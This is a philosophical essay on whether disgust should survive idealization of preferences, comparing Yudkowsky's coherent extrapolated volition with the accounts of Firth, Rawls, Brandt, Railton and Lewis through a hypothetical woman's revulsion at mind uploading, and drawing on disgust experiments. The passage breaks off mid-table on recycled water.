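# What happens to disgust when preferences are idealized: coherent extrapolated volition and related proposals

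## Disgust and the idea of idealized preferences

Helen finds the thought of uploading revolting. Uploading means running a person's mind on a computer by copying the structure of the brain. Nobody has yet done it to a human being, but suppose it works and a powerful AI has the job of doing what Helen wants. Asked whether she wants to be uploaded, she shudders and says no. The simplest explanation is that she wants to stay in her body, in which case the AI should leave her there. But her refusal might also rest on a mistaken belief about the procedure, or on a reaction that would fade within a month of meeting somebody who had gone through it, or on something she cares about deeply and has never managed to put into words. An AI that considered only her refusal would treat her the same way in all these cases.

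Several proposals in philosophy and AI safety replace a person's actual attitudes with the ones she would have under specified better conditions, such as fuller information or more time to reflect. This replacement is called idealization, and the resulting preferences are called idealized preferences. Some philosophers use them to say what is good for a person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI act on the idealized preferences of humanity as a whole. The idea is easy to accept for most wants, because people who choose on bad information usually wish afterwards that they had known better. Disgust is a harder case because it does not behave quite like a belief, and people disagree about whether better conditions ought to remove it at all.

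### The nature of disgust

Disgust is a feeling of revulsion, with an urge to avoid or expel something and a sense that it would contaminate whatever it touched. Much of the standard picture comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin, whose work Nussbaum (2004) sets out at length in *Hiding from Humanity*. Rozin's core case is the prospect of taking an offensive object into the mouth, where "offensive" means that even brief contact with the object spoils good food. Sand and marigolds are not food, but they do not disgust people.

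Rozin distinguished disgust from distaste using two vials of the same substance, which smelled of decay. He told his subjects that one vial contained cheese and the other feces, and those who believed they were smelling cheese usually liked it. Their reactions depended more on what they thought the substance was than on its smell. Disgust also differs from fear of harm. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once someone has removed the poison, but they refuse a sterilized cockroach, and many refuse even to swallow one sealed in a capsule that would pass through them undigested.

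These findings have different implications for idealization. The vial findings suggest that disgust can vanish when a person changes her mind about what she is dealing with, while the cockroach findings suggest that it can persist even when she is completely reassured about safety. Helen's reaction could follow either pattern.

On the usual account, disgust evolved to keep people away from poisons and infections, and human groups later used it to mark norms and boundaries. The philosopher Daniel Kelly writes on the History of Emotions Blog that disgust is malleable enough for a growing child to absorb whatever norms govern her society. He takes that history as a warning, because disgust so easily dehumanizes its targets. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, quoted in Nautilus, doubts that disgust is a straightforward extension of the body's defences and calls it "a psychological nebula". Whatever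 its origin, people now feel disgust at practices and imagined futures as well as at substances. Helen's disgust is of this wider kind, and "revulsion" is a convenient word for it.

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) directly studied reactions to uploading in four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with nano-machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. People who valued purity norms, or who scored high on sensitivity to sexual disgust, condemned him more. In the pilot study of 268 Americans, aversion to germs did not predict their judgments, even though the story involves foreign particles entering the bloodstream. In another study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library judged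 the scientist similarly whether his mind was uploaded to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Laakasuo later said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and could not explain it.

The links to disgust are correlations from exploratory work, so they do not show that disgust causes the condemnation. They do make it unlikely that Helen has merely mistaken uploading for an infection risk, an error that information about hygiene could correct. Other traits also correlate with attitudes to uploading. Science fiction enthusiasts were more favourable, and, surprisingly, people anxious about death and people who condemn suicide were too.

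Not everyone shares Helen's view. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked 128 people recruited online what they thought of uploading before showing them stories about it. Their responses were slightly more favourable than unfavourable. Living on in a robot body had limited appeal, and living as an avatar in a virtual world appealed to the fewest people.

### Kass and the standard reply

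The best-known defence of heeding such reactions is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), in which the bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on human cloning a few months after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, but held that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully articulate. He compared cloning to father-daughter incest even with consent, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. Nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these things, he wrote, yet nobody considers the horror suspect as a result. He held that cloning repels people because they sense, immediately and without argument, the violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange or new.

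In the expanded law-review version of his essay on cloning, Kass (1998) placed the whole burden of argument on anyone who would dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition, though he allowed that its wisdom can be "partially articulated". According to Laakasuo and colleagues, Kass also openly appealed to his disgust in condemning mind uploading while he chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics.

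The standard reply is that many past repugnances were prejudice. Nussbaum lists Jews, mixed-race couples and the novels of James Joyce among the former objects of widespread disgust, and asks whether those reactions also contained wisdom. If Kass says yes, he defends something monstrous; if he says no, he admits that disgust sometimes misleads and needs a criterion for telling good disgust from bad, which he never supplies. She adds that most of his comparison cases involve harm to someone who has not consented, so there is an ordinary argument against them. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason magazine, she contrasts disgust with anger. A parent angry about a murdered child can give reasons that bring others to share the anger, whereas a person disgusted by gay men can offer no comparable reasons. *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014) goes further and argues that the nature of disgust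 makes it unfit for any moral or social purpose.

Against Kass's own use of repugnance the reply succeeds. He wanted a ban without waiting for further argument, and that requires disgust to be highly reliable, which its record does not support. Against Helen it does much less. A list of discredited repugnances does not show that hers belongs on it. Nussbaum's examples are also mostly cases in which disgust led people to degrade others, and Helen degrades nobody by declining to have her own brain copied. (If she recoiled from uploaded people, or wanted the law to forbid them, the parallel would be much closer.)

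Eckl and Deininger (2024) take a middle position in *A Tempered Rationalism for a Tempered Yuck Factor*. They discuss the Belgian Blue, a breed of cattle so heavily muscled that more than 90 percent of its calves are born by caesarean section. Disgust at the animal's bulging veins is a poor reason to condemn the breeders, but disgust at deliberately perpetuating an animal that can hardly give birth may be a response to something that matters. Eckl and Deininger would therefore allow disgust in moral reasoning, provided that people can criticize it when it fits reality poorly.

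Idealization could supply the missing criterion, which would be to trust only the revulsion that would survive better conditions. Kass would probably reject this. He quotes the remark by Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov that man gets used to everything, and he means it as a lament. A reaction can disappear because a person has understood something or because she has grown coarse. Also, if some wisdom cannot be fully put into words, a procedure that works largely through information and argument may miss it.

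### Fred's two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces idealization with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has followed his request without helping him. Fred will be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B, since he asked for box A only because he thought the diamond was there. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To find Fred's volition, the helper imagines a slightly different Fred who knows where the diamond is, and asks what that Fred would choose. This imagined Fred is an extrapolated self, though he differs so little from the real Fred that the extrapolation is easy to miss.

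Helen may resemble Fred. If she refuses only because she wrongly thinks the operators will switch the computer off after a year, her refusal rests on a factual mistake, like Fred's choice of box. But Fred wants the diamond whatever he believes about the boxes, and he chooses a box only as a means to getting it. Helen may want to keep her body for its own sake, and in that case no fact like the diamond's location can show that she chose wrongly.

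Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, takes the same operation much further. It tells an AI to act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more means having true beliefs where one now has false ones or none. Thinking faster means doing more thinking than one had time for, and Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking more cleverly. Being more the people we wished we were means that a desire counts for less if the person would rather not have it, as when Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Having grown up farther together means developing in the company of others, because someone who developed alone in a padded cell would be the wrong person to consult. Under the rest of the formula, the AI acts only where the extrapolation converges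 and people's wishes cohere, and people's idealized wishes can revise the procedure itself.

The farther an extrapolation extends, the more can go wrong with it, and Yudkowsky proposed three measures of these problems. He called the measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- *Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable or has several probable outcomes. His example is a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
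- *Muddle* is the degree to which a wish contradicts itself. Someone who would not want the banana if she got it, and would complain if she did not, is muddled about bananas.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance she would find it blankly incomprehensible.

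Suppose the extrapolated Helen wants uploading. If an afternoon's conversation would persuade the present Helen, the distance is short. If it would take twenty years among uploaded friends, the distance is at least medium, and she could fairly ask why a preference she would take that long to form should bind her today. She would be muddled if she envied the uploads while she had a body but wanted her body back as soon as she lost it.

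Yudkowsky gives disgust two roles. Some readers worry that humanity's extrapolated wishes would turn out vile, and he answers that the extrapolation includes the part of a person that looks at an imagined outcome and says "Yuck". Disgust thus helps people recognise a bad future. Elsewhere in the same essay, he insists that the far future will horrify people of the present however well things go, and his list of possible shocks includes compulsory uploading. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled in disgust from interracial marriage. So a present "Yuck" can't simply be ignored, but it doesn't automatically rule out an outcome either. Whether it counts depends on whether the person who feels it would want it to, since the procedure has to determine which of her desires she wants her volition to include.

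### Feeling, preference and judgment

Helen's "revulsion" can refer to a feeling, a preference or a judgment, which can occur separately. She shudders at the thought of uploading, she prefers that nobody upload her, and she may also judge that uploading is wrong for anyone.

Disgust can persist after it stops affecting what a person wants. Suppose Helen becomes convinced that the procedure is safe, that the upload would be her, and that she would lose nothing she values. The thought still turns her stomach, as the thought of surgery does for many people who go ahead with the operation. She goes ahead too, because her disgust, though as strong as ever, no longer has any influence on what she wants. Rozin's cockroach experiment shows how this can happen, since subjects could know that the cockroach was sterile and still push it away.

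The judgment can also outlast the feeling. After ten years of working beside uploads, Helen might find them no odder than colleagues on the telephone. She might still think uploading is wrong for reasons that don't depend on disgust, such as that it kills the original and leaves a replica, or that only the rich can afford it. Participants in Thornton and colleagues' research raised the second kind of worry about neurotechnology in general.

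Experiments support this separation up to a point. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, reviews studies in which psychologists induced disgust, by hypnosis or with foul smells and filthy rooms, and then asked people to rate the wrongness of various acts. The disgusted groups gave slightly harsher ratings, but their verdicts did not flip. In one comparison from the hypnosis study, the mean ratings were 2.7 and 14 on a 100-point scale, so both groups judged the act not wrong. May compares the effect to that of tiredness. He adds that disgust often follows a moral judgment, in which case it cannot be evidence for that judgment. If he is right, removing the feeling would leave most judgments roughly where they were. But the experiments added disgust from unrelated sources, and none removed the disgust that a person feels at the act itself, which is the kind Helen has. They make it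 plausible that her judgment could survive without the feeling, but they do not show that it would.

The effect of idealization on disgust also depends on what people mean when they say that conduct disgusts them. *You Disgust Me. Or Do You?* (Fileva 2020) starts with a father who gambles away money meant for his newborn child, and a relative who tells him "You disgust me". Sceptics take the remark as a metaphor for anger or disapproval. Fileva argues that moral disgust is a distinct emotion, which resembles physical disgust but takes wrongness as its object. If Helen feels moral disgust at uploading, an argument that persuades her it is permissible removes the object of her disgust, so the feeling should go too. The feeling may remain if it is closer to disgust at a cockroach.

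Fileva also reports a dilemma that Alberto Giubilini poses for appeals to disgust. Someone who calls a practice wrong because it is disgusting argues in a circle, and someone with an independent reason for calling it wrong doesn't need the disgust. The dilemma is a problem for Helen's judgment, at least if it rests only on revulsion, but not for her preference. A person who won't eat oysters because they revolt her has given a good explanation of why she doesn't want any, and she makes no claim about what other people should eat.

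The two surveys of uploading measured different members of this trio. Laakasuo and colleagues asked for judgments about whether the scientist had acted immorally and whether the law should forbid what he did. Thornton and colleagues asked, among other things, about a preference, namely whether people would be willing to exist in a robot body. A participant could consistently defend the scientist's right to his experiment and not want to undergo it herself.

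### Dissolved, kept or indeterminate

Idealization can have any of three results for Helen's revulsion, and the feeling, the preference and the judgment need not share one.

Her preference has *dissolved* if the extrapolated Helen would choose uploading, or would not mind it, under every reasonable way of meeting all the conditions. Her judgment has dissolved if she no longer thinks uploading wrong. Her feeling has dissolved if she can picture the procedure in detail, including the limp body, without recoiling. Saying that disgust has dissolved does not imply that the change is an improvement. Disgust can dissolve as completely through mere repetition as through understanding, and Kass's complaint about what people get used to applies when repetition is the cause.

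An attitude is *kept* if the extrapolated Helen still has it once the conditions are fully applied. For example, she knows what uploading involves, has thought about it for as long as she likes, and still says no. Refusing to think about it is not enough. Yudkowsky describes a Fred who will not consider that the diamond might be in box B, or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be indignant to find box A empty, and he counts that Fred as muddled. A kept preference gives the AI a reason to leave Helen alone, while a kept feeling that she herself disregards gives it at most a reason to be gentle.

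The fate of her revulsion is *indeterminate* if the conditions do not produce a single answer. Perhaps she would come to accept uploading if her sister went first but would reject it for good if a stranger did, and the conditions do not determine which history to use. Or every option might leave her wanting another. More computing power may help if an answer exists and the AI cannot work it out, but it cannot resolve an indeterminate case. Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers both cases, since it includes outcomes that depend on true randomness as well as outcomes that are unknown or too hard to compute.

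In a remark reproduced on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky gives a policy for cases where extrapolation has several possible end points. The AI should act only on the coherent parts of the extrapolation, keep acceptable paths open, and not try to decide the matter itself. If Helen is healthy, the AI would leave her as she is, because the kind of uploading that Thornton and colleagues described to their participants destroys the brain and is irreversible. This is the outcome her disgust favors, although no one has found that disgust to be wise. If she is dying, the policy gives less guidance, because waiting also closes off a path.

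## How idealization proposals treat emotions

Before an AI can work out what Helen would want under better conditions, someone has to specify those conditions. If they include being calm or free of passion, her revulsion may be gone before anyone has learned anything about Helen or uploading. A designer who then announced that her revulsion "does not survive idealization" would only be reporting the conditions he had chosen. Philosophers have proposed several sets of conditions, some of which remove disgust by stipulation, while others test it or leave it in.

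### Firth's observer and Rawls's calm judge

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that ethical statements are about the reactions of an ideal observer. On this view, calling uploading wrong means saying that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) lists the observer's traits as "omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human". Omniscience covers only the non-ethical facts, since the definition would be circular if the observer already knew right from wrong. An omnipercipient observer can picture all those facts vividly, and a disinterested one has no personal stake in the case.

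Whether the ideal observer would share Helen's revulsion depends on what "dispassionate" means. In the strict sense it means without emotion, and an observer without emotion can't recoil from anything. A looser reading excludes only emotions that would bias a judge for or against particular people, such as jealousy or a grudge. The looser reading fits better with what sympathizers admired in the theory. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who praised Firth for explaining why human feelings are "(and properly are) engaged in ethical reflection". On this reading, the observer wouldn't share any part of Helen's revulsion that concerns her own body, because the observer has no body at stake, but an otherwise human observer could still recoil from uploading as a practice.

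Firth also considered giving the observer love and compassion, but decided against it. He thought their value to a judge seemed to lie in knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. The same argument would apply to disgust, because if Helen is shuddering at something real, an omniscient observer already knows about it. Kass could answer that repugnance detects violations, and that a violation isn't one of the non-ethical facts. The observer could know what happens to every neuron and still lack the response by which, on Kass's view, people recognise a violation. Firth's argument about love therefore doesn't refute Kass's view of disgust, though that view may still be wrong.

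Campbell's own observer also lacks disgust, though this is easier to miss. He describes an observer who is properly informed, rational and benevolent, and who otherwise has the simplest psychology that those traits require. None of them seems to require a capacity for disgust, so the observer has none. Because it cares about the welfare of conscious creatures, it would mind Helen's distress, but only as it would mind her having a headache. Accepting Campbell's definition therefore already settles how much her revulsion counts.

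Kawall defends ideal observer theories against the complaint that nobody could know how an omniscient being would react. He argues that people can often predict the reaction, and gives the example of torture, which would provoke a negative attitude in the observer just as it does in us. That is plausible for torture, because an observer with almost any set of traits would react negatively. With uploading, two people could agree on every fact and still predict opposite reactions, because one thinks a dispassionate observer can feel revulsion and the other doesn't.

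Firth remarked that a plausible account of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such a being is so remote from human sensibilities that it is unclear why its decisions should bind anyone. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who is informed and unbiased but judges by feeling. Smith's spectator imagines himself in another person's situation and approves of that person's passion if the one he feels in sympathy matches it. He would therefore test Helen's revulsion by trying to share it. Smith also held that a passion felt in sympathy is weaker than the original, so the spectator might go along with a mild reluctance but not with horror.

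John Rawls used a different sort of filter in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to check principles of justice against people's considered judgments, adjusting each to fit the other, and he excluded judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened. Someone who feels disgusted is plausibly upset, so Helen's "no" to uploading doesn't count if she gives it while shuddering. If she thinks it over calmly a week later and still finds uploading repugnant, that judgment does count, even though she may have formed it because of the shudder. Rawls filters judgments by the state of the person making them, whatever their content. If Helen becomes upset whenever she thinks about uploading, she never forms a considered judgment about it, favourable or not, so an AI that ignored all her upset refusals would still have no grounds for treating her as willing.

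### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt later developed his own theory, which doesn't require calm. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed exposing desires and aversions to facts to see which would remain, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt's definition of it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it" in an "ideally vivid" way and "at an appropriate time". An aversion is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would not.

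Brandt's term "cognitive psychotherapy" is misleading, because he took from psychotherapy only what works through facts and logic. He excluded the influence of prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and "artificially induced feeling-states like relaxation". The last exclusion matters a great deal for disgust, because it means nobody may teach Helen to relax before showing her the procedure. Nor may anyone tell her that her attitude is backward or have a celebrity praise life as an upload. She gets the facts, vividly and more than once. Rawls would wait for her to calm down, but Brandt lets her be upset and looks at whether the facts change her aversion.

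Brandt's procedure is therefore a real test, and its result depends on the psychological question of whether facts can change an emotion like disgust. But his definitions determine what the result means. Brandt noticed that some desires and aversions may withstand the procedure because the person learned them so firmly at an early age, and he accepted that by his definition "these qualify as rational". Oddly, a disgust that Helen learned before she could read might then be rational simply because nothing can change it.

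Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He points out that, by the same definition, a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire to eat, and so does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after his family has left him and he has lost his job. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for aversions that the facts don't affect. Aversions that change on exposure to the facts would be irrational, and those that the facts create or strengthen would be rational. If Helen's revulsion resembles disgust at a sterilized cockroach, Brandt would have to call it rational, but Sennett could call it non-rational.

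Sennett's argument is stronger. If no fact could have changed an aversion, its surviving idealization is no evidence for it. That doesn't mean an AI may ignore the aversion. A preference for blue curtains over green ones is probably non-rational too, but a helper who knew about it would still buy the blue ones.

For Brandt, whether a revulsion is rational also depends on who has it. Suppose Helen's sister feels the same revulsion at the same procedure, and learning the same facts removes the sister's revulsion but not Helen's. Then the sister's revulsion was irrational and Helen's is rational. Sennett objects to this too, because he thinks it should matter how a person ought to respond to the facts, not merely how she does. The objection is strong if an AI must determine whether wrongdoing is involved. It is weaker if the AI only has to decide what to do with Helen, since it isn't strange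 for two sisters to want different things.

### Railton's adviser and Lewis's imagination

Peter Railton (1986) made the idealized person an adviser. On his account, which Shemmer (2011) quotes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" in his present situation if he knew everything about himself and that situation, pictured it all vividly, and made no mistakes in his reasoning or his instrumental rationality.

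These conditions don't mention calm. Instrumental rationality requires taking suitable means to one's ends, so it doesn't rule out an aversion that Helen has for its own sake. Her disgust therefore remains after idealization, and it is also one of the circumstances that the adviser knows about. Suppose the fully informed Helen has come to like the idea of uploading. She may still want the actual Helen to avoid it, because she knows that the actual Helen would spend her first year as an upload in horror. In a similar case from Shemmer, an adviser with a trained palate wants fancy wine for himself but doesn't want his actual self to want it, because an untrained palate wouldn't get enough pleasure from it to justify the price.

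The adviser could also take the opposite view, and wish that Helen wanted uploading and would stop shuddering at it. Shemmer's main complaint is that Railton's conditions don't determine which view the adviser takes. An adviser needs some standard for getting from what he wants for himself to what he should want for somebody in the actual person's position, and full information doesn't provide one. A fully informed adviser who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just be perverse. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting the person's good, which is what the account was supposed to define.

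Shemmer also imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion, though the information permits the conversion without requiring it. The convert then wants his actual self to follow him, but the actual self has no good reason to. Uploading could easily be like this, since the informed Helen might be a convert whose enthusiasms the facts didn't require. Shemmer proposes that the adviser must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. He thinks the resulting account still clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being. But the requirement would protect Helen's revulsion from an adviser who could say only that she would understand if she converted too.

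According to *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), David Lewis (1989) wanted the idealized person to have completely accurate powers of imagination but did not insist that she know every truth. People already do something like this when they aren't sure whether an option would be good for them. They try to picture it more fully and put more trust in the resulting desire. To meet Lewis's condition, Helen would have to picture the whole of uploading, including the body on the floor and a dull afternoon six years later when she is answering letters inside the computer.

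Lewis leaves disgust in, and his condition may even strengthen it, because a person who pictures the body accurately has more to recoil from. Unlike most emotions, disgust can also stop a person from meeting the condition. Helen may turn away when she pictures the body and never get to the dull afternoon. Her refusal would then be weak evidence of what she would want if she had met the condition.

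### CEV and the part that says "Yuck"

In a paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm place CEV in the same family as the theories of Brandt, Railton and Lewis. CEV differs from Firth's theory because Yudkowsky explicitly considered choosing which emotions to extrapolate and rejected the idea.

Yudkowsky replies to readers who expect vile results that extrapolation works through the part of a person that reacts with "Yuck" to an awful outcome, not the part that imagines it. He adds that anyone who finds humanity rotten is comparing it with something nicer, which also came from a human mind, the only place where an AI could find it.

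If this is right, a designer who removed people's capacity to recoil from imagined futures would remove part of what the AI was supposed to consult. But Yudkowsky uses "Yuck" loosely. His argument doesn't depend on nausea or contamination, and it would work equally well if people felt pity or dread. In his argument, disgust counts as one of a person's reactions but has no special authority.

He then supposes that someone biases the procedure towards positive emotions by extrapolating compassion and leaving out hatred. That person must already have decided that compassion is positive and hatred isn't. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate the capacity for making such decisions, as part of people's wish to be better, without guessing in advance how the decisions will come out. The same argument applies to disgust. Nussbaum's distrust of disgust and Kass's respect for it are both human judgments, and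 CEV would extrapolate people who hold either. Deleting disgust from the start would settle their dispute in Nussbaum's favour before anyone had reflected on it.

The AI still discounts some emotions, but each person's own attitudes determine which. It may discount Fred's murderous hatred only because Fred himself hopes to outgrow it. Likewise, it may discount Helen's revulsion if she regards it as an embarrassing reflex, but not if she would be ashamed to lose it.

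Extrapolation can also add revulsion. Yudkowsky wants the AI to anticipate what he calls "the predictable moral revulsions of tomorrow's selves", so that people can find out now which of their ordinary practices will horrify them later. One of his candidates is keeping chimpanzees in cages. The extrapolated Helen might accept uploading and be appalled that anyone had ever let a healthy mind die with its body. A strictly dispassionate observer could not be appalled, so a designer who used one to remove prejudices would also miss new horrors.

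Muehlhauser and Helm are less wary of choosing in advance. They find extrapolation attractive partly because it may simplify people's values by updating "the accidental products of culture and evolution". They also suggest a possible technical shortcut, based on neuroscientists' distinction between a valuation system that repeats whatever worked before and one that pursues goals using a model of the world. They suggest that researchers might read a person's values off the second system alone, since people might not endorse the valuations of simpler systems that are "blind" and "stupid" by comparison.

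They offer this as an example of how research might proceed, and they don't discuss where disgust belongs. If it belongs with the simpler system, an engineer's choice of which neurons to read would remove Helen's revulsion at the measurement stage, without anyone asking her. An accidental origin is also a poor reason to drop a value, since people's love for their children is a product of evolution too.

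### Enoch's question

All these proposals correct people's attitudes before relying on them. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies the correction if attitudes make things valuable. Sobel explains Enoch's argument using Enoch's example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure the battery is charged, because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, there would be no such reason, since whatever the watch showed would be right.

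Idealizing a desire looks a lot like making an instrument more accurate so that it better tracks something independent of it. Enoch concludes that most people who idealize face a dilemma. If they think idealized desires track some independent value, then attitudes are not what make things valuable. If they are instead adjusting the desires to get more plausible answers, the adjustment is ad hoc. Enoch exempts anyone who openly offers a revised understanding of value to replace the ordinary one. Sobel remarks that this exemption weakens the conclusion considerably, because many prominent idealizers, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, offered their theories in that spirit.

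Sobel's main reply is that the idealizer wants the person to know what she is choosing. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour somebody likes best. The experimenters cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can do all this double-blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. Sobel takes the ideal from Henry Sidgwick, who wanted the desirer to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". An idealization that can't provide such a forecast, he adds, loses this rationale.

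Suppose a designer removes Helen's disgust and finds that she would then accept uploading. If her attitudes determine whether uploading is good for her, he has changed what determines the answer. He can say that disgust distorted her view of uploading's real value only if he thinks uploading has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. He would then need evidence that disgust is a poor guide to that value, and if he had that evidence, it isn't clear why he would need to consult an extrapolated Helen at all.

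Sobel's reply doesn't help this designer, because it only justifies improving Helen's picture of uploading, and the test was meant to discover how she responds to the improved picture. If Helen answers in a room that smells of rotting fish, the designer should air the room, because the smell, like the toothpaste, has nothing to do with what she is judging. But removing her disgust at uploading itself is like numbing the tongue of a woman who hates pistachio and then recording that she no longer minds it.

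Sobel's argument might allow a designer to suspend disgust temporarily. If disgust stops Helen from picturing uploading properly, an AI could work out how she would picture it with less disgust, and then how she would respond to that picture with her usual disgust. This would improve the forecast, and the response would still be hers. A perfect forecast should also include how long her revulsion would last. If it would fade within a month of uploading, fear of a lifetime of horror gives her no reason to refuse. She could still refuse, perhaps precisely because she would get used to being uploaded.

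Enoch's question applies to CEV in a slightly different form, because Yudkowsky doesn't hold that extrapolated wishes make anything good, and he denies that a CEV has any moral authority. But he still needs a reason for correcting people's wishes before acting on them. Part of his reason is that people want the correction, which is why the formula includes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Bernard Williams defended idealization on the similar ground that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being factually informed. Sobel rejects this as a general justification. It is convincing enough in the case of Fred and his boxes, since nearly everybody would like to know where the diamond is. But people have no comparable general wish to be rid of disgust, so on this ground an AI could set Helen's disgust aside only if she wanted it to.

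The table sets out where each proposal leaves revulsion at uploading.

| Proposal | Condition | Effect on disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer (1952) | Omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, otherwise human | Removed by stipulation if "dispassionate" means without emotion; partly left in if it means without personal bias |
| Rawls's considered judgments (1971) | Not made when upset or frightened | Removed from the moment of judging; calm repugnance left in |
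| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy (1979) | Repeated, vivid exposure to relevant facts, without induced calm | Tested; counts as rational if it survives |
| Railton's adviser (1986) | Full and vivid information, no cognitive error, no lapse of instrumental rationality | Left in, as a fact about the person advised |
| Lewis's imaginative acquaintance (1989) | Accurate imagination of the option | Left in, possibly stronger |
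| CEV (2004) | More knowledge, faster thought, closer to the person one wishes to be, grown up farther together | Left in at the start; discounted if the person would want that |

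## What more knowledge does to disgust

Knowing more is the first of Yudkowsky's conditions and the easiest to accept. The argument that it would remove disgust is simple. Helen recoils from uploading because she believes it would harm or contaminate her. Her belief is false, and people stop recoiling once they learn that such a belief is false. An extrapolated Helen would have no false beliefs about uploading, so she would feel no revulsion.

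Plenty of ordinary disgust works like this. A man who thinks he has found a hair in his soup stops being disgusted when he sees that it is a strand of saffron. But the argument fails if Helen's reaction doesn't rest on a belief about harm or contamination, if the belief is true, or if the reaction persists after she gives up the belief. Psychologists have mostly studied this with food and drink, where they can be sure which beliefs are false.

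### Cockroaches and fudge

Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, studied how 50 people reacted to things that were harmless but unpleasant to think about. A drink became undesirable after brief contact with a sterilized dead cockroach. For juice, the average rating fell by more than 100 points, according to Improbable Research's *Understanding Stigma with a ‘Dogfood Sandwich’* (2013). People also rejected good fudge shaped like dog feces, and they liked a laundered shirt less if someone they disliked had worn it. All 50 subjects showed some such reactions.

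Rozin and his co-authors explained the results with two principles that anthropologists had used to describe magic in traditional cultures. According to the law of contagion, things that have touched stay in contact permanently, so the juice keeps something of the cockroach. According to the law of similarity, an image is equivalent to the thing it resembles, so the fudge has some of the nastiness of feces.

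The fudge is a bigger problem for the argument than the sterilized cockroach. Someone who refuses the juice may suspect that the sterilization failed, but nobody who knows she is looking at fudge suspects that it is feces. *The laws of sympathetic magic* (Rozin and Nemeroff, 1990) reports that people often refuse a realistic fly even when they know it is candy. Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?* gives the example of people who resist drinking water in which an experimenter has dunked a plastic cockroach. In these cases, it is hard to name a false belief that information could correct.

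*Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) found that most people who refuse the fudge or the cockroach's leftovers know that the refusal has no scientific justification, and stand by it anyway. They may also hold a hidden magical belief, but if so, it coexists with the correct belief, and teaching them the correct belief again won't help. If they hold no magical belief, there is nothing to correct.

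These refusals require little sacrifice, since a person who turns down one glass of juice can have another. They may also be specific to eating. In *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007) thought that flaws in the original fudge study made its result hard to understand. They showed 105 participants photographs of objects, including chocolate in the shape of feces, and asked how disgusting each was in general and as possible food. The food context made a substantial difference. Helen isn't going to eat anything, so her reactions may not be as strong. But she could still respond to a resemblance. If she pictures the uploaded man's limp body, she may recoil as she would from any corpse, though she knows that his mind is running a few feet away.

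### Recycled water

Recycled water is a better test, because people have a practical reason to get over their disgust and engineers can tell them exactly what happened to the water. Rozin, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, surveyed 2,680 people in five American metropolitan areas, mostly while they waited for trains. When asked whether they would drink recycled water that was certified safe, 49 percent said yes, 38 percent were uncertain and 13 percent said no.

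Roughly 400 of these people also rated their willingness to drink various kinds of water on a scale from 0 to 10. Raw sewage scored 0.46, and the ratings rose as the treatment became more thorough, as expected from the argument. But sewage that had been boiled, evaporated and condensed into pure water scored only 5.04, while ordinary tap water, which is less pure, scored 6.98.

The averages combine ratings from very different people. The table breaks down the mean ratings by how people had answered the question about certified recycled water.

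| Water | Unwilling | Uncertain | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
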